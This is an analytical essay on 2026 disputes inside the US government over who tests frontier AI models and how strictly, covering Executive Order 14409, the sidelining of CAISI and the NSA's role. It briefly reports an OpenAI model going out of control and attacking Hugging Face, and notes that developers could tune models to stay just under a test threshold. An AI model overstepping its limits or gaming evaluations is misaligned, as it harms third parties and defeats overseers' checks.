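# Disputes inside national governments over AI security policy, and how they shape the rules for frontier AI

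## How a government disagrees with itself, and how we can know

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The draft set up a voluntary way for the government to examine such models before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony (Fortune 2026).

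The people who disagreed worked for the same president, had recently worked for him, or ran companies he listens to. Congress and the courts had no part in the dispute. Such disputes are old and fairly ordinary. A national government's departments have separate missions, budgets and legal powers, and every new subject raises the question of who will handle it and how strictly.

AI is awkward for governments because one model can fall under several departments at once. It is a commercial product because a company sells it. If it can find flaws in software, it is also a hacking tool, which worries the agencies that defend networks and interests the agencies that break into foreign ones. If it is sold abroad, it may count as an export. Anthropic's model Mythos raised most of these concerns at once in the spring of 2026. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Mythos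 found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and that national security officials then argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should evaluate such models before release.

Overlap like this is common. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in American food safety, according to the legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012). Congress could merge them, but it rarely merges agencies because its own committees, officials and interest groups become attached to the existing division of responsibilities. The largest merger of the past half-century, which created the Department of Homeland Security, came only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Freeman and Rossi also see advantages in overlap, since a second agency brings different expertise and gives some protection if the first one fails.

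### The American bodies

Each of the bodies below has a mission and, because of it, something to win or lose from a rule on frontier models.

- The Commerce Department promotes American business and licenses many exports. Its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with their developers. Voluntary civilian testing gives that centre its purpose. Commerce officials argue, by The Next Web's account, that companies would stop cooperating if the intelligence agencies took over.
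- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems. It belongs to the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War. Early access to a model that finds software flaws helps the NSA in both attack and defence. A rule that hurried every flaw into public repair would help the defenders and cost the attackers some of their openings.
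- Homeland Security contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, utilities and other operators defend theirs. It wants early warning of what new models can do. It loses standing whenever another department gets to coordinate the repairs.
- The Treasury looks after the financial system, an obvious target. Its prominence in the 2026 order puzzled people: a technology industry source asked Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), what expertise it had in finding software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect that the explanation is the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. New authority can also arrive without money. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested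 funds for the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order told it to form.
- The White House has offices of its own: the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the budget office and the staff of the National Security Council. They run few programmes, and their influence comes from drafting texts and deciding who attends meetings. A text that names one of them secures it a place in later decisions.
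- Outside advisers and company executives have no agency to protect, though the executives have release dates. What they have to lose is access to the president.

### How departments settle a common position

Officials call the machinery for settling these differences the interagency process. For security questions it runs through the National Security Council (NSC), which has used much the same ladder of committees since 1989, as Lawfare, a site on national security law, recounts. The Trump administration set out its version in January 2025, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025):

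1. A policy coordination committee, with NSC staff in the chair and assistant secretaries around the table, works out the options.
2. The Deputies Committee, made up mainly of the departments' second-ranking officials, checks the analysis and settles what it can.
3. The Principals Committee, at cabinet level, may set policy on matters that do not need the president, but only by full consensus. Every voting attendee has to choose the same option or formally abstain.
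4. If they fail to agree, and at least one of them formally refuses to concur, the question goes up to the NSC itself, where the president presides.

The Treasury and the Pentagon are members of the council. Homeland Security is a member only when the council meets on homeland security matters. The memorandum does not list Commerce, the department that tests AI models, so Commerce attends when the national security adviser invites it.

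The system of interagency committees has also shrunk. In May 2025 the administration moved to cut the NSC staff to about half of its 350 people. Officials complained to Axios, in *Scoop* (2025), that the many layers of committees slowed decisions. Others said that the cabinet was united and its departments had no disputes that required them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration places dozens of National Security Council officials on leave*. The fight over frontier models a year later makes that claim hard to believe. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, complains that interagency meetings have slowed and that Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser. The association is not neutral, because its members help staff such meetings, but officials who approve of the change describe it the same way.

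An executive order, the president's written instruction to the executive branch, follows a second path. Kevin Richards, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, describes it in *Executive Orders* (2021), drawing partly on another scholar's interviews with former officials. Someone in an agency or the White House writes a draft. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) circulates it to interested agencies, which argue over the wording, often through three or more drafts. Justice Department lawyers check that it is lawful, and the White House staff secretary checks that the president's offices are satisfied with it. The president then receives the text with a memo on the remaining disagreements and decides whether to sign. Presidents rarely intervene before this stage.

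The procedure rests on an order that John F. Kennedy issued in 1962, which sets no penalty for ignoring it, and Richards notes that presidents have issued important orders without following it. A late telephone call to the president therefore breaks no law, but it lets one person reopen a text that the departments thought they had settled, without any of them there to respond.

### What the words in a directive do

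A directive usually names a lead agency, which carries out the task and makes the decisions, and the other agencies it must involve. Freeman and Rossi rank the forms of involvement by how much they burden the lead agency. The weakest is a statutory provision that the agency "may consult" others, which it generally could have done anyway. Next is a requirement to consult, after which the agency may do largely as it likes. Stronger provisions require it to respond publicly to the other agency's comments, or to follow that agency's recommendations unless they conflict with the law, as the federal energy regulator must when it licenses hydroelectric dams. The strongest is concurrence, which lets the other agency block an action by withholding its agreement.

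A law's wording can understate the power it gives an agency. The Endangered Species Act only requires agencies to consult the wildlife services, but in practice this is close to a veto, because an agency that disregards their advice risks penalties and defeat in court.

The executive order that Trump signed in June uses several of these phrases. It appeared in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). "Through" identifies the subordinate who does the work, as when the secretary of war acts through the director of the NSA. "In consultation with" identifies those who must be heard, as when the Treasury forms the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. After consulting a list of officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be before the order's provisions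 apply to it. Commerce is not on that list, although it must be consulted by the departments designing the wider scheme.

The instruction that OMB look for grant money "in coordination with" the National Cyber Director and CISA is less clear. The phrase suggests that the agencies work out a decision together, which is more than hearing each other's views, but the order does not define it or say whether a coordinating agency can hold up the result. The order also says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Consultation under it therefore lacks the judicial backing that gives the Endangered Species Act its force, and an agency that feels ignored can only complain to more senior officials.

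The kind of legal instrument matters as much as the wording, because it determines who can undo the outcome.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The same president or a successor; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated; a court |
| Agency rule | An agency, under power from a statute, usually after inviting public comment | The agency, by making a new rule; Congress; a court |
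| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Congress, by another statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company, or two agencies | Usually either party, by withdrawing |

Executive orders are the quickest policies to make and the easiest to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one policy that Bill Clinton reversed in 1993, George W. Bush restored in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed again in 2009. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety lasted until Trump's first day back in office. A president also cannot use an order to bind companies without a basis in the Constitution or a statute.

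Agency rules move more slowly. Most agencies must send their significant rules to an office within OMB, which circulates them to other departments and has a procedure for handling conflicts, as the Administrative Conference of the United States explains in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026). Agencies can also divide responsibility for a field by memorandum. In a 1954 memorandum, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that, as a rule, only one of them would bring a case over any given prescription drug advertisement. Freeman and Rossi compare these memoranda to contracts that courts will generally not enforce.

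### Two kinds of dispute

In a jurisdictional dispute, or turf dispute, agencies argue over who has the authority, the budget or the information. In a policy dispute, they argue over what the rule should require, regardless of who administers it. People on the same side in one kind of dispute can be on opposite sides in the other.

Suppose an official at CAISI thinks that her centre, not the NSA, should test frontier models, and that testing should be compulsory. Her secretary wants it to be voluntary and brief. She sides with the secretary against the NSA over who runs the tests, but if the NSA's officials also want compulsory testing, she agrees with them on that policy and disagrees with the secretary. She may have to choose between strict tests run by the NSA and weak ones run by her own centre.

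Real disputes are harder to sort, because officials defend turf with arguments about policy. Commerce's claim that companies will not cooperate with spy agencies may be true, but it is also one that a department worried about its budget would make. Sometimes you can distinguish the two motives by an official's behaviour. An official who drops the objection once his own agency gets the job was probably arguing about turf.

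### Weighing the evidence

Officials do most of this arguing in private. Much contact between agencies is informal and leaves little on paper. The Administrative Conference notes that American freedom of information law exempts many of the written exchanges over rules, and the Institute for Global Affairs observes in *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* that the law does not cover White House files at all. Historians can compare memoranda, minutes and letters from a dispute decades old, but the public knows about one in 2026 mostly from what unnamed people told reporters, usually when they had something to gain by talking.

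Accounts of why the signing was cancelled differ widely. Trump said publicly that he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI, as Binkley and O'Brien reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Some anonymous sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that "doomers" had wanted the order, wording that a supporter of the order would not use. These explanations could all be true. Only the president's comes from a named source, but the reason he gave publicly may not be why he cancelled the signing.

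A leak is decent evidence that a dispute exists and of what one side wants people to believe about it, but poor evidence of motive. It is more credible when people with opposed interests tell the same story, or when a source admits something that hurts his own side. Leaks are also a skewed sample of what happens inside a government, since officials who are losing have more reason to call a reporter than officials who have reached agreement.

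A draft text is firmer evidence, because it fixes the wording at one moment. But it may be an old version or reflect only what one department wanted, and a description of a draft is weaker evidence than the draft itself. The Next Web wrote that the May order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and created reporting requirements for developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who relied on a leaked copy, describe a voluntary scheme with the NSA leading the benchmarking. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that only the signed order includes the secretary of commerce in the consultations. The Next Web's description is probably mistaken, unless it rests on an earlier draft.

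A signed text shows which agency received which task but not who won the argument, and comparing it with the draft only narrows the possibilities. BGR reports that the government's period of early access fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30, and that some in industry had pushed for 14. That change is equally consistent with a compromise with the companies and with a department having always thought 90 days too long.

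Memoirs supply the names and reasons that official texts leave out, but they appear years later, and their writers have reputations to protect. They are most useful on what the writer personally did or saw, and most believable where they embarrass the writer. Researchers can check them against the archives. The NSC memorandum of 2025 requires the Principals Committee to record its votes, so some of today's disputes may eventually become clear, though a dispute settled by telephone may leave no minutes.

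Because the evidence varies so much in quality, it helps to ask the same three questions about every case. What did each side want, authority over the policy or a different rule? Did the dispute end through a committee's consensus, a president's decision, an act of Congress, a court's judgment, or one agency going ahead on its own? And what changed in the text between the last disputed version and the one that took effect?

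## Who tests frontier models: the Commerce Department against the security agencies

Until the spring of 2026, a small office in the Commerce Department did most of the federal government's testing of frontier models. By November, the NSA's director had authority to decide how capable a model must be to need special handling, the office had stopped publishing its results, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House. Officials on both sides agreed that the government should test models but disagreed about who should do it. The dispute was mostly about jurisdiction, although the choice of tester also determined much about the tests.

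### A testing centre inside the standards body

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 inside NIST, which does not regulate companies, so the institute tested models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the institute's new directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued the testing.

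In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The administration also told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish its findings where appropriate. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. By May 2026 it had also completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, including some of models that had not been released.

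No statute gives the centre any of these duties, so the White House can reassign them without asking Congress. The centre also has a small budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year government loan. By that count, the British equivalent gets roughly six times as much; Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight. The centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it is hard to recruit testers whom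 companies would pay far more.

Congress has started to fix some of this. In late June the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill provides $20 million a year, which according to Transformer is the most a House spending rule allowed. Obernolte thinks the work will need closer to $100 million.

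### Mythos Preview and the fight in May

Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, the first version of its flaw-finding model Mythos, in April 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. Uren (2026) writes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Mozilla gave much of the credit to the software it had built around the models, and had already found many complex flaws with an older model. Mythos was therefore probably part of an existing trend, but it was the model that got the cabinet's attention.

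Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and gave it to a limited group of technology and Wall Street companies. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* says that the model led the administration to speed up work it had already begun on AI security, with Wiles in charge.

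A model's hacking ability affects who should test it. Expertise in pathogens and toxic chemicals is spread across the government, and no intelligence agency holds most of it, but the NSA specializes in breaking into computers. It was already testing Mythos by May, according to people who spoke to Defense One for *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*.

When the argument over CAISI's future began, its director, Chris Fall, had been in the job for only a few weeks. In April Commerce had first chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House forced him out four days into the job. Some officials believed the cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from June, reprinted by Hindustan Times. If they were right, the removal had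 little to do with the rivalry between agencies over testing.

On 5 May Commerce announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them to the public. According to Uren, CAISI took the announcement down that Friday. The following Monday the link led to an error page, and later to the centre's home page, but Reuters could not say why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. A month later, the Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the page while they finished the executive order. The testing seems to have continued.

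On 11 May, the Post published *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. It reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a larger part in evaluating models. One source called it a "knife fight". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had proposed an evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Commerce officials resisted. All of this came from anonymous sources describing an unpublished plan, but the vanished web page, which anyone could check, supports their account.

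Neither the order nor the draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May includes the proposed centre. By then officials had apparently chosen a different approach. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) quoted people who expected classified testing to go to the NSA, which already had the staff for it.

### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

The text in the Federal Register splits the work on frontier models as follows.

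| Task | Who decides | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and design the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury; the Pentagon, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Determine the threshold for a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director; the science adviser; the director of CISA; others from the Pentagon as appropriate |

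The three departments in the first row must also coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include almost anyone.

The order requires consultation with Commerce only on the design of the tests, and it never mentions CAISI. Some press accounts gave Commerce a larger role than the order does. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, for example, listed NIST among the bodies that would build the benchmark. The Treasury's role is also odd, because it helps build the benchmark but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

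The order is ambiguous about the role of the NSA's director. After telling the departments to determine the threshold, it says that the director shall make "such a determination". Read strictly, this means he sets only the general threshold, but many readers, including Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, think he also decides whether each model meets it. They are probably right in practice, since the threshold is classified and few people outside his agency will know exactly where it lies. But another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an agency. Commerce officials could cite that clause to try to regain a role.

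The Commerce Department gained a little from the late addition of its secretary to the consultations, which BGR spotted, but it still decides nothing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole May draft, which required the departments to consult the director of NIST. The other roles are the same in both texts. A cabinet secretary can take an objection to the president, which the head of a standards body can rarely do. The new wording also lets Lutnick decide which of his experts' views the other departments hear. He may have asked for the change, or a lawyer may have noticed that the draft referred to the Pentagon and Homeland Security by their secretaries but to Commerce only by its institute.

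Developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The government tells them the result only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to label its product.

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) thought that splitting the work between economic and security agencies suited the technology but would cause constant friction. He called it a mystery that CAISI, with its experience, was not at least a co-lead. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that often criticises the security agencies, shared the doubts about the Treasury's expertise.

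### From the order to the autumn

Trump issued a national-security memorandum in the same week as the order. It told intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, names the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among the recipients. According to the Journal, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The omission is weaker evidence of a demotion than the order is, because a memorandum to security agencies would naturally focus on them. But a year earlier, the Action Plan had given CAISI the job of assessing AI threats.

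Then Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the order. The Hindustan Times article's sources for this account saw the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI. David Sacks took neither side and warned that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever ran it. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

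Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, praising the NSA's expertise and asking them to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its results "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued largely from competition with China. Researchers and businesses had learned about the security flaws in Chinese models from the DeepSeek evaluations, which they could not have done if the evaluations had been secret.

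Fall resigned in July after about three months, according to International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026). The same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told the July hearing that the incident showed how urgent CAISI's work was. Kratsios, one of the two officials Budd had written to, agreed that the centre could use more money, so the White House was then supporting the centre's budget while restricting its output.

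The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials did tell developers that it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), Cairncross was urging the whole world to adopt American open-weight models. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release would arguably matter more for these models than for any others.

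Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry conference, "We want access to all the models." *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) explains that "access" could mean using a commercial service, running a copy on government machines or testing security on classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant or whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One, the NSA was already experimenting with Mythos by testing the defences of American military networks and measuring how well the model found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

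### What the dispute changed

The effect easiest to trace to the dispute is that CAISI stopped publishing, which no clause of the order requires. The instruction to stop went out within about a week of the order's signing. Sources named one of the officials who demanded the halt, and he had tried a month earlier to place testing within the intelligence community. The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but the Associated Press found in November, three months after the White House declared the framework complete, that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

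The decision to classify the tests is harder to attribute to one side. Both the May draft and the signed order call for a classified benchmarking process, so officials had settled the point by 21 May, during the weeks when the Post and others were reporting on the dispute. A process led by the NSA was always going to be secret, but a serious test of hacking ability would probably have had secret parts under Commerce too. The security agencies extended the secrecy to the whole process, with no published summary.

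The order also ties the threshold to cyber capabilities alone. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would fall outside it. The Action Plan had covered biological, chemical and nuclear dangers too. Mythos is enough to explain the narrowing, since officials wrote rules for the immediate danger, and industry liked a narrow threshold. Sacks wrote that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The dispute will matter if officials want to add biological risks, because they will have to bring in other experts or ask the NSA to judge something outside its field.

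### The case for the security agencies

Testers need to know what skilled attackers can already do to judge whether a model's hacking ability is alarming. The NSA's staff know which flaws are being exploited, how long it takes to turn a bug into a working intrusion, and which defences stop one. A civilian laboratory has to measure models mainly against published flaws and its own exercises. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools.

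Even critics of the order accept part of the argument for secrecy. Hickok grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also helps because a developer that knows the questions can tune a model to stay just under the threshold.

The NSA also uses the models. People who spend months using a model to defend real networks, or to look for vulnerabilities in foreign networks, will learn things about it that a short test misses. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says private testing companies lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

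These are good reasons for the NSA to take part, and I think they would be decisive if hacking were the only danger. They are weaker reasons for it to control the threshold, because the NSA could supply secret test material to a civilian agency's programme. They also do not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing studies of DeepSeek.

### The case for Commerce

Published results let outsiders check and use the government's work. Hickok complains that under the order, Congress gets no unclassified summary, the government's auditors have no role, and researchers and smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it evenly. Many infrastructure operators' security staff will not know either. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no obvious place to complain.

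Commerce also says that developers trust it, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since 2024, three more companies joined in May, and OpenAI asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. But Anthropic kept working with the NSA while suing the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so the prediction that companies would refuse to cooperate with spy agencies looks too strong. It is also unclear how much developers benefit from CAISI's tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their latest models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

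The better argument is that testing frontier models requires more than the NSA's expertise. Developers worry that models could help people make biological and chemical weapons, which Uren observes is not the agency's field. The everyday behaviour of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without human prompting, is also outside its expertise. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test these agents, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked will miss serious mistakes made along the way.

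The NSA also has an interest in carrying out cyberattacks, which conflicts with helping to choose which companies get early access to models that find security flaws. No public evidence shows that the NSA has distorted a test for this reason. But outsiders cannot check a classified test, and Hickok expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify models for their use. The NSA's disputes with NIST over encryption standards in the 1980s and 1990s centered on the same suspicion.

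Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because its main mission is economic growth. For that reason, some lawmakers on the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department. Obernolte's bill would order a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate office within the department.

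Uren, Himes and Budd all want both the Commerce Department and the security agencies involved. Uren states this most clearly, arguing that the government should draw on the intelligence agencies wherever they have the expertise but should not put them in charge of assessing models, because AI affects too much besides security. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides when the two sides disagree. The order already settles that question for cyber capabilities.

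### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre had by then become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce, while a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Each explanation favours the side that gave it, but if the Commerce official's account is true, Lutnick had offered to share control before the "knife fight" became public.

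On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others replied that staff who work near the president get more attention and perhaps more money.

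The events of June lend that reply some support. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days before, and Transformer concluded that its findings had little influence on the decision. Independence does little for testers if officials don't consult them. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. But the American officials would answer to Cairncross, who had told their centre to stop publishing. They might gain influence over decisions while the public learned even less about their work.

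The intelligence side gained a second role in AI policy in October, when Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate that policy across the government. Cairncross had wanted to place the evaluation centre in the office Clayton heads.

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would divide the work differently. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, and developers would have to give the NSA their models before release. The NSA's reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying a model. Commerce would regain a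 say in the rules, and the NSA would take on subjects in which its expertise is doubtful.

The administration has itself worked on private checks. On 3 December its AI task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The article mentions no role for CAISSI.

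## How much review: the order shelved in May 2026 and signed in June

While departments argued over which of them should test frontier models, the president's advisers disagreed about how much testing to ask for. They disputed how long officials should have a model before anyone else got it, and whether a voluntary scheme would stay voluntary. Competition for authority explains less of this dispute than of the one between departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained some tasks from the June order, but White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had no department to enlarge, and David Sacks had given up his post as AI adviser in March.

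### The camps

The fullest account of who wanted what is a Wall Street Journal article from September, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Its sources said Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted more scrutiny. Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, frequently urged Trump to keep oversight light. Many of the sources seem to have been officials annoyed with Sacks, so the article is better evidence of what he did than of why he did it.

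Sacks based his argument mainly on China's AI progress. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that he told Fox Business in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. An American review cannot delay those models. If attackers will soon have such tools anyway, the useful response is to repair the systems they would attack, and holding back American developers does not help with those repairs.

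He also worried that a later president or Congress could easily make a voluntary scheme compulsory once the government had a benchmark, a staff and a habit of seeing every model early. Görgen reports that Sacks raised this fear with a senior White House official even after drafters had added a clause against mandatory licensing. In September he said that product liability law and measures against fraud were largely sufficient for now.

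That last argument is the weakest, because a court can make a developer pay only after an attack, and a bank needs the warning beforehand. The argument about China is better, but it counts against the order less than Sacks implied, because much of the order is about repairing systems. The text in the Federal Register directs CISA to speed up the defence of civilian networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Sacks objected mainly to the section on early access.

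Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross were thinking about the next few months. Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could wreak havoc on the banking system. A senior official told the Journal that Mythos was a "red flashing light" that set off days of round-the-clock calls. Their best argument is that if defenders get a model first, they can fix the flaws it finds before criminals can use it to look for them, an advantage that disappears once everyone has the model. This argument doesn't depend on any view about AI's long-run dangers, so critics described the order poorly when they complained that "doomers" wanted it.

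Repairs also take time to do well. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another reprinted Journal article, reports that in November patches for flaws that AI had identified caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. The outages are a reason to want a longer interval before release, but they also show that finding flaws faster does not by itself make anyone safer.

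Some accounts describe a third camp at the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, are said to think voluntary review is too weak. The argument for that view is that a voluntary scheme lets the least careful developer stay out. But *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Michael closer to Sacks, among people who worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. He may hold both views, since a Pentagon official can want guaranteed access for the military and still dislike rules that delay commercial releases. One of the descriptions may also be wrong, and Michael's position is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

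Elon Musk is also hard to assign to one side. According to press accounts, he lobbied against the May order, but in September he joined others in backing a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of new models. Vice President JD Vance worried about attacks on water and power utilities, but he told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like a Trojan horse.

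### Sacks's investments

Some administration officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit by blocking regulation. He was a special government employee while he served as AI adviser, and the Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell some of its AI holdings but let it keep others. The firm's portfolio includes many AI startups and a stake in Musk's SpaceX, which now develops frontier models. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. The Journal printed no reply from Sacks on this point.

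The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't tell us much about his motives, because someone who expects AI to do well under light rules will probably both invest in it and argue for light rules. Companies that wanted more oversight had interests too. Görgen notes that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and affiliated organisations, by the Journal's count, and Huang gave money for the new White House ballroom. Everyone who had influence with the president on this subject had a stake in the outcome, except perhaps some of the officials.

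### From drug approval to a voluntary scheme

A White House team negotiated the order for months and consulted a range of executives. About three weeks before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went on Fox Business and compared the coming framework to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles drugs. A manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. A similar rule for AI would require a government licence for every frontier model, which was what Sacks feared.

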